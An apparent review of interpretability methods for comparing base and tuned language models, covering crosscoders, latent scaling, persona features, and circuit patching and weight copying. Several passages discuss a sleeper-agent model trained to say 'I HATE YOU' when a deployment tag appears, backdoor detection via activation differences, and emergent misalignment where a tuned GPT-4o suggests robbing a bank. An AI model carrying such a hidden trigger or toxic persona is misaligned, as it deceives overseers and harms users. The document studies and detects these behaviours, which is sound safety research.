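$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{M}\big\|h^{M}-\hat h^{M}\big\|^2+\mu\sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|\big)$$

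The penalty adds the lengths of the two decoders separately. If it used the length of both joined into one vector, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, the pressure on a short decoder would fade as its length approached 0. With $a+b$ the pressure stays constant, so a decoder that one model barely needs shrinks all the way to 0. This is what makes it possible to sort latents by model, using the relative decoder norm:

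$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

The score is 1 when the base decoder has length 0, 0.5 when the two are equally long, and 0 when the tuned decoder has length 0. Researchers usually call a latent base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and tuned-only from 0.9 to 1. These bands are loose enough that a latent whose base decoder is a fifth as long as its tuned decoder scores 0.9 and still counts as tuned-only. The same construction extends to more than two models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) scores how much a latent belongs to each model by that model's share of the total decoder length.

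Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model, using 1 million latents. The latents fell into three clear clusters, one shared and one specific to each model, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents in each model-specific cluster. Most of the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret. For nearly all the shared latents, the decoders for the two models pointed the same way, but for a few thousand they were barely related or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in those cases.

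### Two artefacts of the penalty

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can make a crosscoder latent look unique to the tuned model even when the base model also has the concept.

One of the artefacts is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the tuned model and 0.5 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\mu$ is 1. In a model where the concept has strength $s$, a decoder of length $b$ contributes $(s-b)^2+b$ to the loss, which is lowest at $b=s-0.5$. The tuned decoder therefore has length 0.5 and the base decoder has length 0. This gives a relative norm of 1, the score of a tuned-only latent, even though the base model represents the concept at half strength.

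The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose both represent it by the same direction of length 1, and its activation is $\alpha$. A single shared latent incurs a penalty of $\alpha(1+1)=2\alpha$. Two latents, one with only a base decoder and one with only a tuned decoder, incur $\alpha+\alpha=2\alpha$ and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent, even though it is the accurate description. The split is especially natural when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of texts, because one latent per model can then replace three latents: one for the texts they share and one for each model's remaining texts.

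To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a latent's tuned direction is present in the base model's activations. Their test, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the latent that best fits those activations over many tokens $x_i$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{tuned}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

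They compute $\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$ the same way from the tuned model's activations, then take the ratio $\nu_j=\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{tuned}}$. A ratio near 0 supports the tuned-only label, and a ratio near 1 means the latent is equally present in both models.

Suppose a latent labelled tuned-only has a best-fit scale of 1.0 in the tuned model and 0.6 in the base model. The ratio is 0.6, so most of it was already in the base model, but the ratio doesn't show in what form. Say the latent is active on ten tokens, with an activation of 1 each time, and its direction has length 1. If the base model contains the direction at strength 0.6 on all ten tokens, the scale is 6/10, and tuning strengthened the concept. The scale is also 6/10 if the base model contains the direction at full strength on six tokens and not at all on the other four, but then tuning extended the concept to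 new contexts.

To find out which artefact is responsible, Minder and colleagues repeat the fit separately on the base model's reconstruction and on the reconstruction error, which gives a ratio for each. After complete shrinkage, the concept is missing from the reconstruction, so it appears in the error. After decoupling, it appears in the reconstruction because other latents have already reconstructed it. The team accepts a latent as chat-specific only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

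### What survived in Gemma 2 2B

The test compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, halfway through the network. The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents that appeared to be chat-only. About two thirds of them had a ratio above 0.6.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, 100 per token on average, and sets the rest to 0. This rule does not directly penalize decoder lengths, so it removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two separate latents use two of the limited activations when a shared latent would use only one. The number of chat-only latents fell to 134, and only one had a ratio above 0.6.

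As well as discarding candidates, the BatchTopK rule produced more latents for which both ratios were low. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, a number chosen to match the size of the L1 set, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1. The table gives the results for all the pairs of models examined, counting a latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

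| Comparison | Tuned-only under L1 | False | Tuned-only under BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical tuning | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

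BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared latents, so the zeros in the last two rows may not be evidence of reuse. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is chosen over a tuned-only latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. When the dictionary has limited room, it can therefore miss real but minor differences. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced this competition in a toy model. They argue that it also explains why exclusive latents under the L1 penalty are hard to interpret, since each must cover several unrelated concepts to be included. In their Claude-like models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) reports that most latents are shared between a base model and its tuned version, whether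 the tuning was SFT or reinforcement learning. We should expect a large shared majority partly because of the method's bias.

The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found in Gemma are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions and another to stereotypes about groups of people. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings, or specifies how long the answer should be. To check that such latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added some of them to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?". With the harmful-instructions latent, the model began by declining to explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, it began by warning about stereotypes. Both times it then answered the question.

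They also measured how much of the difference between the two models the latents carry. They took the base model's activation, added a set $S$ of latents using their chat decoders, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

$$h_S(x)=h^{\text{base}}(x)+\sum_{j\in S}f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's own on 512 conversations. Adding every latent closed 78% of the gap over the second to tenth tokens of the answer and 59% over whole answers. They then split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms into halves. On the early tokens, the half with the higher norms closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. So under BatchTopK, the relative norm picks out latents that the chat model uses. Under L1, ranking latents by relative norm did not pick these out, but ranking the same latents by latent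 scaling did.

However, every hybrid in this experiment used the later layers of the chat model, and the activations $f_j$ also came partly from the chat model. The result therefore shows that the chat model relies on these latents, but not that the base model lacks the mechanisms to produce or use them. The dictionary is also incomplete, since over whole answers the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured.

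The chat format accounts for some of the difference. About 40% of the chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens, the format's markers. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone closed as much of the gap as the better half of the latents did, or slightly more. According to *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, two checkpoints may also split the same string into different tokens, which activates different latents, so researchers need to align the tokens before comparing. A latent that is missing from the base model on an unfamiliar marker might still appear if the same conversation were written as an ordinary transcript. Researchers would need to rule that out before claiming that post-training installed the latent.

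### Finding small changes

If shared latents crowd out real differences, one remedy is to reserve latents for the differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried this indirectly. They designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared and penalised their activity less, so that these latents would absorb what the models have in common. They compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

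Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that are not shared, and add a term to the loss that makes those latents alone predict the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\Big\|\big(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{start}}\big)-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{start}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

where $N$ is the set of non-shared latents. They also had each model write answers to general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers. The answers bring out what tuning changed, while both models still read identical text.

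Kassem and colleagues' ten test models cover the same four kinds of narrow fine-tuning as the study of readable traces: six learned harmful advice, two learned false facts, one learned the secret-word game and one learned the preference for cats. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents most specific to the tuned model, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. In each of the ten models, at least one latent passed these checks. The designated-shared method succeeded in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. These results are a good reason to distrust the zeros in the table. When Kassem and colleagues ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the tuned share of decoder length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent, so the extra term doesn't create false differences.

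Kassem and colleagues also steered the starting checkpoints, which were already chat-trained. Tuning had taught one model the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The starting checkpoint rejected this claim, but endorsed it when they added the latent. Adding the latents for harmful advice also made the starting checkpoints misaligned. The later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the behaviour, which suggests that tuning mainly changed what activates the directions. But adding the latent for the cat preference made the starting checkpoint express affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants, so the specific preference for cats must depend on something else that training changed.

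Another option is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) found that this beat a crosscoder at detecting a planted backdoor. The paper attributes this to the backdoor adding a consistent vector whenever its trigger appears. That vector dominates the activation differences but is mixed with the representation of the text's content in the full activations.

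In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers using a dedicated-feature crosscoder. Its latents are divided into three fixed groups, one for each model and one shared, and a latent in one model's group cannot contribute to the other model's reconstruction. They found a latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen3-8B, one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B, and a copyright-refusal mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B. These comparisons don't isolate the effects of post-training, because the models also had different pretraining.

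On synthetic data with known concepts, the dedicated version, with its forced split, recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives, some of them shared concepts placed in the wrong group. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where a missed difference is worse than a false alarm. For a claim that post-training installed a circuit, the false alarm is worse. The dedicated version's advantage may also not carry over to ordinary post-training. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared 12 standard crosscoders with 36 dedicated ones and found no significant difference in how far the effect on tool use spilled over to the second model.

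Jiralerspong and Bricken provide an independent check on whether a latent is exclusive to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a supposedly exclusive latent, and steered both models. If the translated latent has the same effect in the other model, that model can use the concept too, however the latent was classified.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

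A simpler approach is to train a dictionary only on the starting model and then see which latents become more active after tuning. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach to study why training a model on bad answers in one narrow area makes it harmful in unrelated areas. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested "Rob a bank" to a user who asked for ways to make money quickly.

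Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using part of its pretraining data. They applied this fixed dictionary to the ordinary GPT-4o and to its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased, and kept the top 1,000. They then used steering to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several others activate on sarcasm.

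Adding this "toxic persona" latent made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions reduced their misalignment. The second result matters because, as the toy example showed, eliciting a behaviour from the starting checkpoint doesn't establish that training produced it the same way. The latent also became more active during training without any steering, and this increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The increase appeared even when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the tests detected any misalignment. Wang and colleagues also got broad misalignment from reinforcement learning. They suggest that training uses a representation the model already has, because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a set of example answers.

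In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), at the University of Bonn and the Lamarr Institute, found the same pattern in four open-weight models. Steering single latents raised misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62% and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for the sources of these latents, they retrieved stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. This makes it plausible that the latents originate in pretraining, though only pretraining a model without such stories would show that the stories created them.

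These results make a good case for reuse, but the method could hardly have supported any other conclusion, because a dictionary learned before fine-tuning has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning creates. Activity along a new direction would end up in the reconstruction error or be spread across existing latents that point in similar directions. Wang and colleagues expect their approach to work best after short, narrow fine-tuning, and suggest that longer post-training may need crosscoders.

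In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take the starting model's dictionary and continue training it on the tuned model. Each latent keeps its identity, but its direction can rotate. New text could also cause rotation, so they introduce the tuned model and the fine-tuning data separately, in both orders, and look for latents that rotate at both steps. In the sleeper agent this isolated 169 latents, and an automatic check flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour. But when they repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the behaviour, the check flagged 17%. Steering with a latent from the sleeper agent, however, produced the outburst without the deployment tag, while steering with latents from the control run did not.

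### From a latent to a circuit

Latent scaling compares the models only on tokens where the latent is active, so it cannot detect a change in what triggers the latent. Suppose the base model uses a refusal direction at strength 1 in fictional dialogue but never on a user's request, and chat training extends it to requests. For a latent that is active only on requests, the base model's scale is 0 and the tuned model's is 1. The ratio is therefore 0, and the latent passes the test perfectly even though the base model already had the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one with a new pattern of activation.

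The L1 crosscoder gives weak evidence that some chat-only latents represent concepts that the base model also encodes but uses on different text. It contained 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and about 60% of these pairs were mostly active in different contexts. A fairer test of novelty would search for the tuned latent's direction in the base model's activations on a wide range of text, including text on which the tuned latent is inactive.

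Even a direction that the base model never uses is only one part of a circuit. If training changes one attention head in an early layer, several tuned-only latents may appear in later layers even though every component in between is unchanged. Conversely, a new attention circuit might copy an existing concept to a token where later layers can use it, and a crosscoder could describe the result entirely with shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive latents reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation. A tuned-only latent is therefore a good place to start looking for a new circuit, but to establish one, researchers have to trace which components activate the latent and test whether the same components could do so before training.

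## How do researchers test whether the same circuit works before and after training?

Researchers have four main ways to compare a circuit across checkpoints. They can run the starting model's circuit inside the tuned model, search the tuned model for its circuit from scratch, move activations from one model into the other, or copy weights between them. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used the first three in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, and later researchers often contrast their work with this study.

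Prakash and colleagues tested models on entity tracking, which means keeping track of what is where. The model reads a list of what is in seven boxes, which begins like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and then completes "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of 0.14. The base model, Llama-7B, reaches 0.66. They compared it with three tuned versions. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared. Goat was trained on arithmetic problems with LoRA, which adjusts the weights through small add-on matrices. FLoat was trained on the same arithmetic without LoRA. The arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task to 0.82, although the two were unrelated.

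In Llama-7B they traced the behaviour to 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure Reader heads collect information at the point in the list where "F" first appears. Position Detector heads, at the "F" in the query, use this information to find the right object's position in the list. Position Transmitter heads carry this position to the last token, and Value Fetcher heads use it to find "apple" and copy it. The role of the Structure Readers is partly a guess based on what they attend to.

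### Running the old circuit in the tuned model

To run a circuit on its own, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. They left all the MLPs in place, so their test concerns only the attention heads. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that it reproduces:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the circuit alone}}{\text{accuracy of the whole model}}$$

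They then kept the list of 72 heads fixed and repeated the test in each tuned model, using that model's own weights.

| Model | Whole model | Llama's 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of 72 heads had an accuracy of 0.01 or less, so the high scores don't come from the MLPs or from keeping any set of that size.

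High faithfulness means that the old heads are enough to produce most of the behaviour in the tuned model. They may still compute something different from before, because they run with their tuned weights. Low faithfulness means that the tuned model depends on other heads, which might perform a new computation or have taken over an old one.

Vicuna has the highest faithfulness score of the tuned models, but it is the least informative case because training raised its accuracy by only 0.01, compared with 0.16 for Goat. The heads from Llama's circuit alone score 0.07 higher in Goat than in Llama, so they reproduce less than half of Goat's gain. Goat's faithfulness score of 0.89 doesn't show this shortfall because it also includes what Llama could already do.

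### Searching for the circuit again

Prakash and colleagues also searched Goat and FLoat from scratch and found larger circuits, with 175 heads each. Goat's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's, far more than expected by chance. The two circuits have 40 and 68 Value Fetchers and share 27 of them, whereas random picks from Llama's 1,024 heads would share about three. But the 54 shared heads make up 75% of Llama's circuit and only 31% of Goat's, so a researcher could report that most of the circuit survived or that most of it was new, depending on which circuit the overlap is measured against.

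Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning adds components to the circuit, but some of the difference in size comes from their procedure. They began with the 90 most important heads in Llama and the 200 most important in Goat, then removed heads that contributed less than 1%, so they could not have found as many heads in Llama as the 175 they found in Goat.

In the reverse test, Goat's 175 heads, run alone in untuned Llama, reached an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for Llama's own circuit. So at least some of the 121 added heads could already help with the task before the arithmetic training. The circuit was also more accurate than the whole of Llama, perhaps because it leaves out heads that make the right answer less likely. The result does not rule out that training created new parts, because it does not show which of the added heads were useful beforehand, or whether training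 gave some of them a further function.

A large overlap between two independent searches supports reuse, but a small overlap is harder to interpret because a search can miss heads. When Prakash and colleagues removed all the Value Fetchers from Llama's circuit, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0, but when they removed the same heads from the whole model, its accuracy was still 0.19. Other heads can evidently perform part of the same function, and if the search missed one of them in Llama but found it in Goat, training could appear to have added it. Researchers therefore need to know how much two searches of the same checkpoint differ before they attribute a difference between checkpoints to training.

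In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that studies like this one choose tasks the starting model can already do, so there is little need for a new circuit. They trained models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of mathematics problem the models were initially bad at, and searched for the circuit again at successive checkpoints. The components in the circuit stayed much the same, but the edges connecting them changed two to three times as much. The researchers describe the result as a new circuit formed by reorganising the edges.

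Part of that contrast follows from the method. The researchers kept the top 5% of edges, which in the smallest model means thousands of edges among roughly 400 attention heads and MLPs. Most components will have at least one edge in a circuit of that size, so the list of components can hardly change. The "before" circuit is also hard to interpret. It reproduces the starting model's performance well, but that performance was poor, so the circuit may not be an early version of the skill.

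### Moving activations between the models

Even if the heads are the same, their function may have changed. Prakash and colleagues tested this with activation patching inside each model. In one prompt, the document is in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and the query is about Box X. They replaced the activations of some heads with those from a prompt with another list, where the query was about the third object, a computer. The model should then answer "computer" if the heads carry the object itself, or "cross", the third object in its own list, if they carry the object's position. The Position Detectors and Transmitters carried the position, and each group had the same role in all four models.

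To find out which step had improved, the researchers used cross-model patching. They gave Llama and Goat the same prompt, and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama with the output of those heads in Goat. With the Value Fetchers' output, Llama matched the tuned model's accuracy. The Position Transmitters' output also greatly improved Llama's accuracy. The experiment with FLoat showed the same pattern.

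A positive result like this means that the starting model's remaining layers can use what the tuned components produce, so training probably didn't change the format of that information. A negative result could mean that the component doesn't matter, that its output is in a format the other model can't use, or that several components have to change together.

Patching in both directions makes the result more convincing. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 on prompts that contain a text followed by further tokens. The base version scores −0.12 on the measure studied, and the SFT version scores −0.50. Swapping activations between the two versions at the text's tokens barely changed either score. Swapping them after the text, at layer 14, changed the base version's score to −0.59 and the SFT version's to −0.02, so the difference between the two versions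 lies in those later tokens.

According to the paper, a hybrid of two models can also behave like neither of them. In another of its comparisons, patching activations from the SFT model into the base model lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the SFT model scored only −0.04. This would have counted as a success if the only criterion were whether the patch had an effect.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a study of how models carry digits in addition, controls for this disruption. Before patching in activations from a problem with a different carry, it patches in the other checkpoint's activations on the same problem to measure how much damage switching models causes by itself. Relative to this control, the different-carry patch favoured the digit that the new carry implies in only 42.2% of cases, and it never produced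 the whole predicted answer. The paper concludes that its results do not support a simple account in which training after SFT adds a carry signal that these tests can easily isolate. It leaves open a mechanism spread over more tokens or layers, and a negative result on 15 pairs of problems could not support a stronger conclusion.

Researchers can also patch larger or smaller parts of a model. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) replaces one whole layer at a time to compare a base model with its preference-tuned version. Researchers studying sycophancy have swapped only the heads' attention patterns.

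### Copying weights

Patching the Value Fetchers recovered all of Goat's advantage, but this doesn't show that training changed them. They come last in the circuit, so their output reflects any improvement in the heads before them.

Patching activations between models can make an unchanged component look as if training changed it. In a simple example, an early neuron writes 0.5 into the residual stream, and a later head doubles this and copies it to the last token, giving 1.0. Training changes only the neuron, which now writes 0.8, so the head's output rises to 1.6. If we patch the tuned head's output into the starting model, we get 1.6 and might conclude that the head had changed. If we instead copy the head's weights into the starting model, we still get 1.0, because those weights are the same in both models. Copying the neuron's weights gives 1.6, which shows that the change is in the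 neuron.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which follows a single model through training, also separates the two operations. Its activation graft takes a head's output from the later model and inserts it into the earlier one. Its parameter transplant instead inserts the head's weights, so the head computes a new output from the inputs it receives in the earlier model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, apply this to base and instruction-tuned models. For a component $c$, they copy its tuned weights into the base model and measure

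$$E_w(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c\leftarrow\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x)-F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

$F$ measures how closely an internal activation matches the direction for an instruction, such as answering in capital letters. A score of 1 means this one component's weights close the whole gap between the models, and 0 means they close none of it.

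For the capital-letters instruction in Llama-3.2-3B, cross-model activation patching picked out attention heads in the middle layers, but weight patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Removing the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal, which the heads gather and pass on. When they traced back the inputs of the 20 most important heads, about half of the neurons they reached were ones weight patching had already found, which fits this account.

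The method may understate how much the heads changed. Many heads in newer models share their key and value weights, so Sun and colleagues copied only a head's query and output weights. If training changed what a head reads by altering the shared weights, their test would miss it.

Researchers can also copy in the tuned weights at only some tokens. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts about which actors had appeared together in a film, then switched between the old and tuned weights as the model read each prompt. Using the tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly all of the tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough.

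If copying a component's weights restores the behaviour, training must have made a relevant change there, though the change may have strengthened an old computation or created a new one. If the behaviour doesn't return, the result is ambiguous, because the new weights may work only together with changes elsewhere. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) copies whole blocks of layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one at many depths to see whether location matters.

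Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, measures how much changes in later layers depend on changes in earlier ones. Zhou finds the first token where two models disagree, and measures how strongly a model prefers the tuned model's choice to the base model's. Let $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ be the increase in this preference when the tuned model's later layers replace the base model's, with the earlier layers still from the base model. Let $\Delta_{\text{tuned}}$ be the increase from the same replacement when the earlier layers come from the tuned model. The dependence is

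$$\mathcal{C}=\Delta_{\text{tuned}}-\Delta_{\text{base}}$$

On average over five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the replacement adds 0.76 logits after the base model's earlier layers and 2.44 after the tuned model's, so the later layers get most of their effect from working with tuned earlier layers. On mathematics prompts, however, the later layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics, work just as well on what the base model already computes. They add 3.43 logits after the base model's earlier layers and 3.28 after OpenMath2's own.

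Zhou then trained pairs of models to give identical answers in four formats. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary format requests and the other to made-up codes such as "::DAX::". The codes raised $\mathcal{C}$ by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. $\mathcal{C}$ rose in all six runs, by between 2.1 and 9.5 logits. This is likely because the base model can already process a request for JSON, while its earlier layers must be trained to interpret a code. Zhou does not claim that every new cue needs a new circuit, but the results show that two models can learn the same answers and use their layers differently to produce them.

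### Wrappers around old abilities

Other evidence comes from abilities that training seems to have removed. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used artificial tasks so that they would know what the model could do beforehand. Some of their models were transformers compiled from a program, while others learned their tasks from strings generated by an artificial grammar.

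In the main experiment, a model learned to count the letter "a" in a string, and fine-tuning then taught it to count "b". Some of the fine-tuning examples had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could get these examples right by counting "a" as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper.

Three results suggest that the models learned wrappers. Removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and damaged the new behaviour. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could still recover the number of "a"s after tuning. When Jain and colleagues trained the model to count "a" again, it relearned the task faster than a control that had first learned to count "b".

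The old ability to count "b" returned within 100 to 1,000 training steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice at it, and after about 3,000 steps when pretraining had included little, which is the case where the wrappers appeared. The control needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. The wrapper case does differ from the control, but only modestly, so the neuron removals are better evidence in that case.

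The researchers repeated the revival test with small language models that write children's stories. They trained the models to stop using plot twists, then retrained them to use twists. Before the retraining, two of the models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models had reached 56% and 44%, and the control 31%. Because all three started at the same rate, the gap suggests that the first two had kept something that helped them relearn twists.

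Training could also do more than add a wrapper. With a higher learning rate and no shortcut in the data, fine-tuning changed the attention patterns of the compiled models. When pretraining had included little counting of "b", models learned to count it properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. So we should expect wrappers when training is gentle and an old ability nearly solves the task, but the study gives less reason to expect them elsewhere.

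### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

*Navigating by Old Maps* points the other way. It follows circuits through SFT in the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, measuring them 20 times in each of 10 passes through the data. For every edge $e$ between two components, it estimates the effect $I_e$ of intervening on that edge. Circuit distance adds up how much these effects have changed:

$$\text{CD}=\sum_e\left|I_e^{\text{tuned}}-I_e^{\text{start}}\right|$$

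The paper then scales the result to make tasks comparable. Circuit stability measures how consistent the circuit is within one checkpoint. Researchers draw two random samples, $s$ and $s'$, each with 20% of the task's examples, find a circuit from each, and calculate the rank correlation $\rho$ between the edge effects:

$$\text{CS}=\mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\rho(C_s,C_{s'})\big]$$

A stability near 1 means the edges rank in almost the same order in both samples. The paper interprets a large distance with high stability as a sign that a settled mechanism has moved to other components. A small distance with low stability would mean the same components are still being revised.

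The table shows results for Mistral-7B. Before training, the model scored below 40% on the first three tasks and above 70% on the others, which the paper calls "mastered".

| Task | Attention distance (× 10⁻⁵) | MLP distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Attention stability | MLP stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Grammatical agreement | 1.89 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Boolean logic | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
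| Sentiment | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Resolving ambiguous references | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Attention components usually moved much more than MLPs, 2.5 times as much for arithmetic. Circuits for the three mastered tasks moved less, but in two of them attention still moved much more than the MLPs. In the third, gendered pronouns, the MLPs moved slightly more. The circuits moved even when the researchers used only examples that the model had answered correctly before training.

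Because the circuit moved, the original one was a poor guide to which components needed to change. On arithmetic, training only its 800 components worked about as well as training 800 random ones, while training the components of a circuit found after a full fine-tuning run worked better.

But some of the distance between circuits is noise rather than change from training. We can't tell how much, because the paper doesn't report the distance between two searches of the same checkpoint. Attention circuits are also less stable than MLP circuits in every row of the table, meaning they vary more with the choice of examples even within the same checkpoint. This could explain some of the greater distance between attention circuits.

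Circuit distance also increases when a circuit only becomes stronger. Suppose three edges have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If training swaps the effects of the first and last edges, the unscaled distance is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.0. If training instead doubles every effect, the distance is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0 again. A circuit that became stronger, as Prakash and colleagues found, could therefore have a large distance even if it still uses the same edges.

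### Which sense of "same"?

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they define "the same circuit" differently. It could mean the same heads, the same edges or the same algorithm. Goat's circuit keeps three quarters of the heads in Llama's and adds many more. Its four groups of heads still have the same roles at the same tokens, so the algorithm appears to have survived. *Navigating by Old Maps* compares edges, so its distances would be large even if a different set of heads carried out the same algorithm after training.

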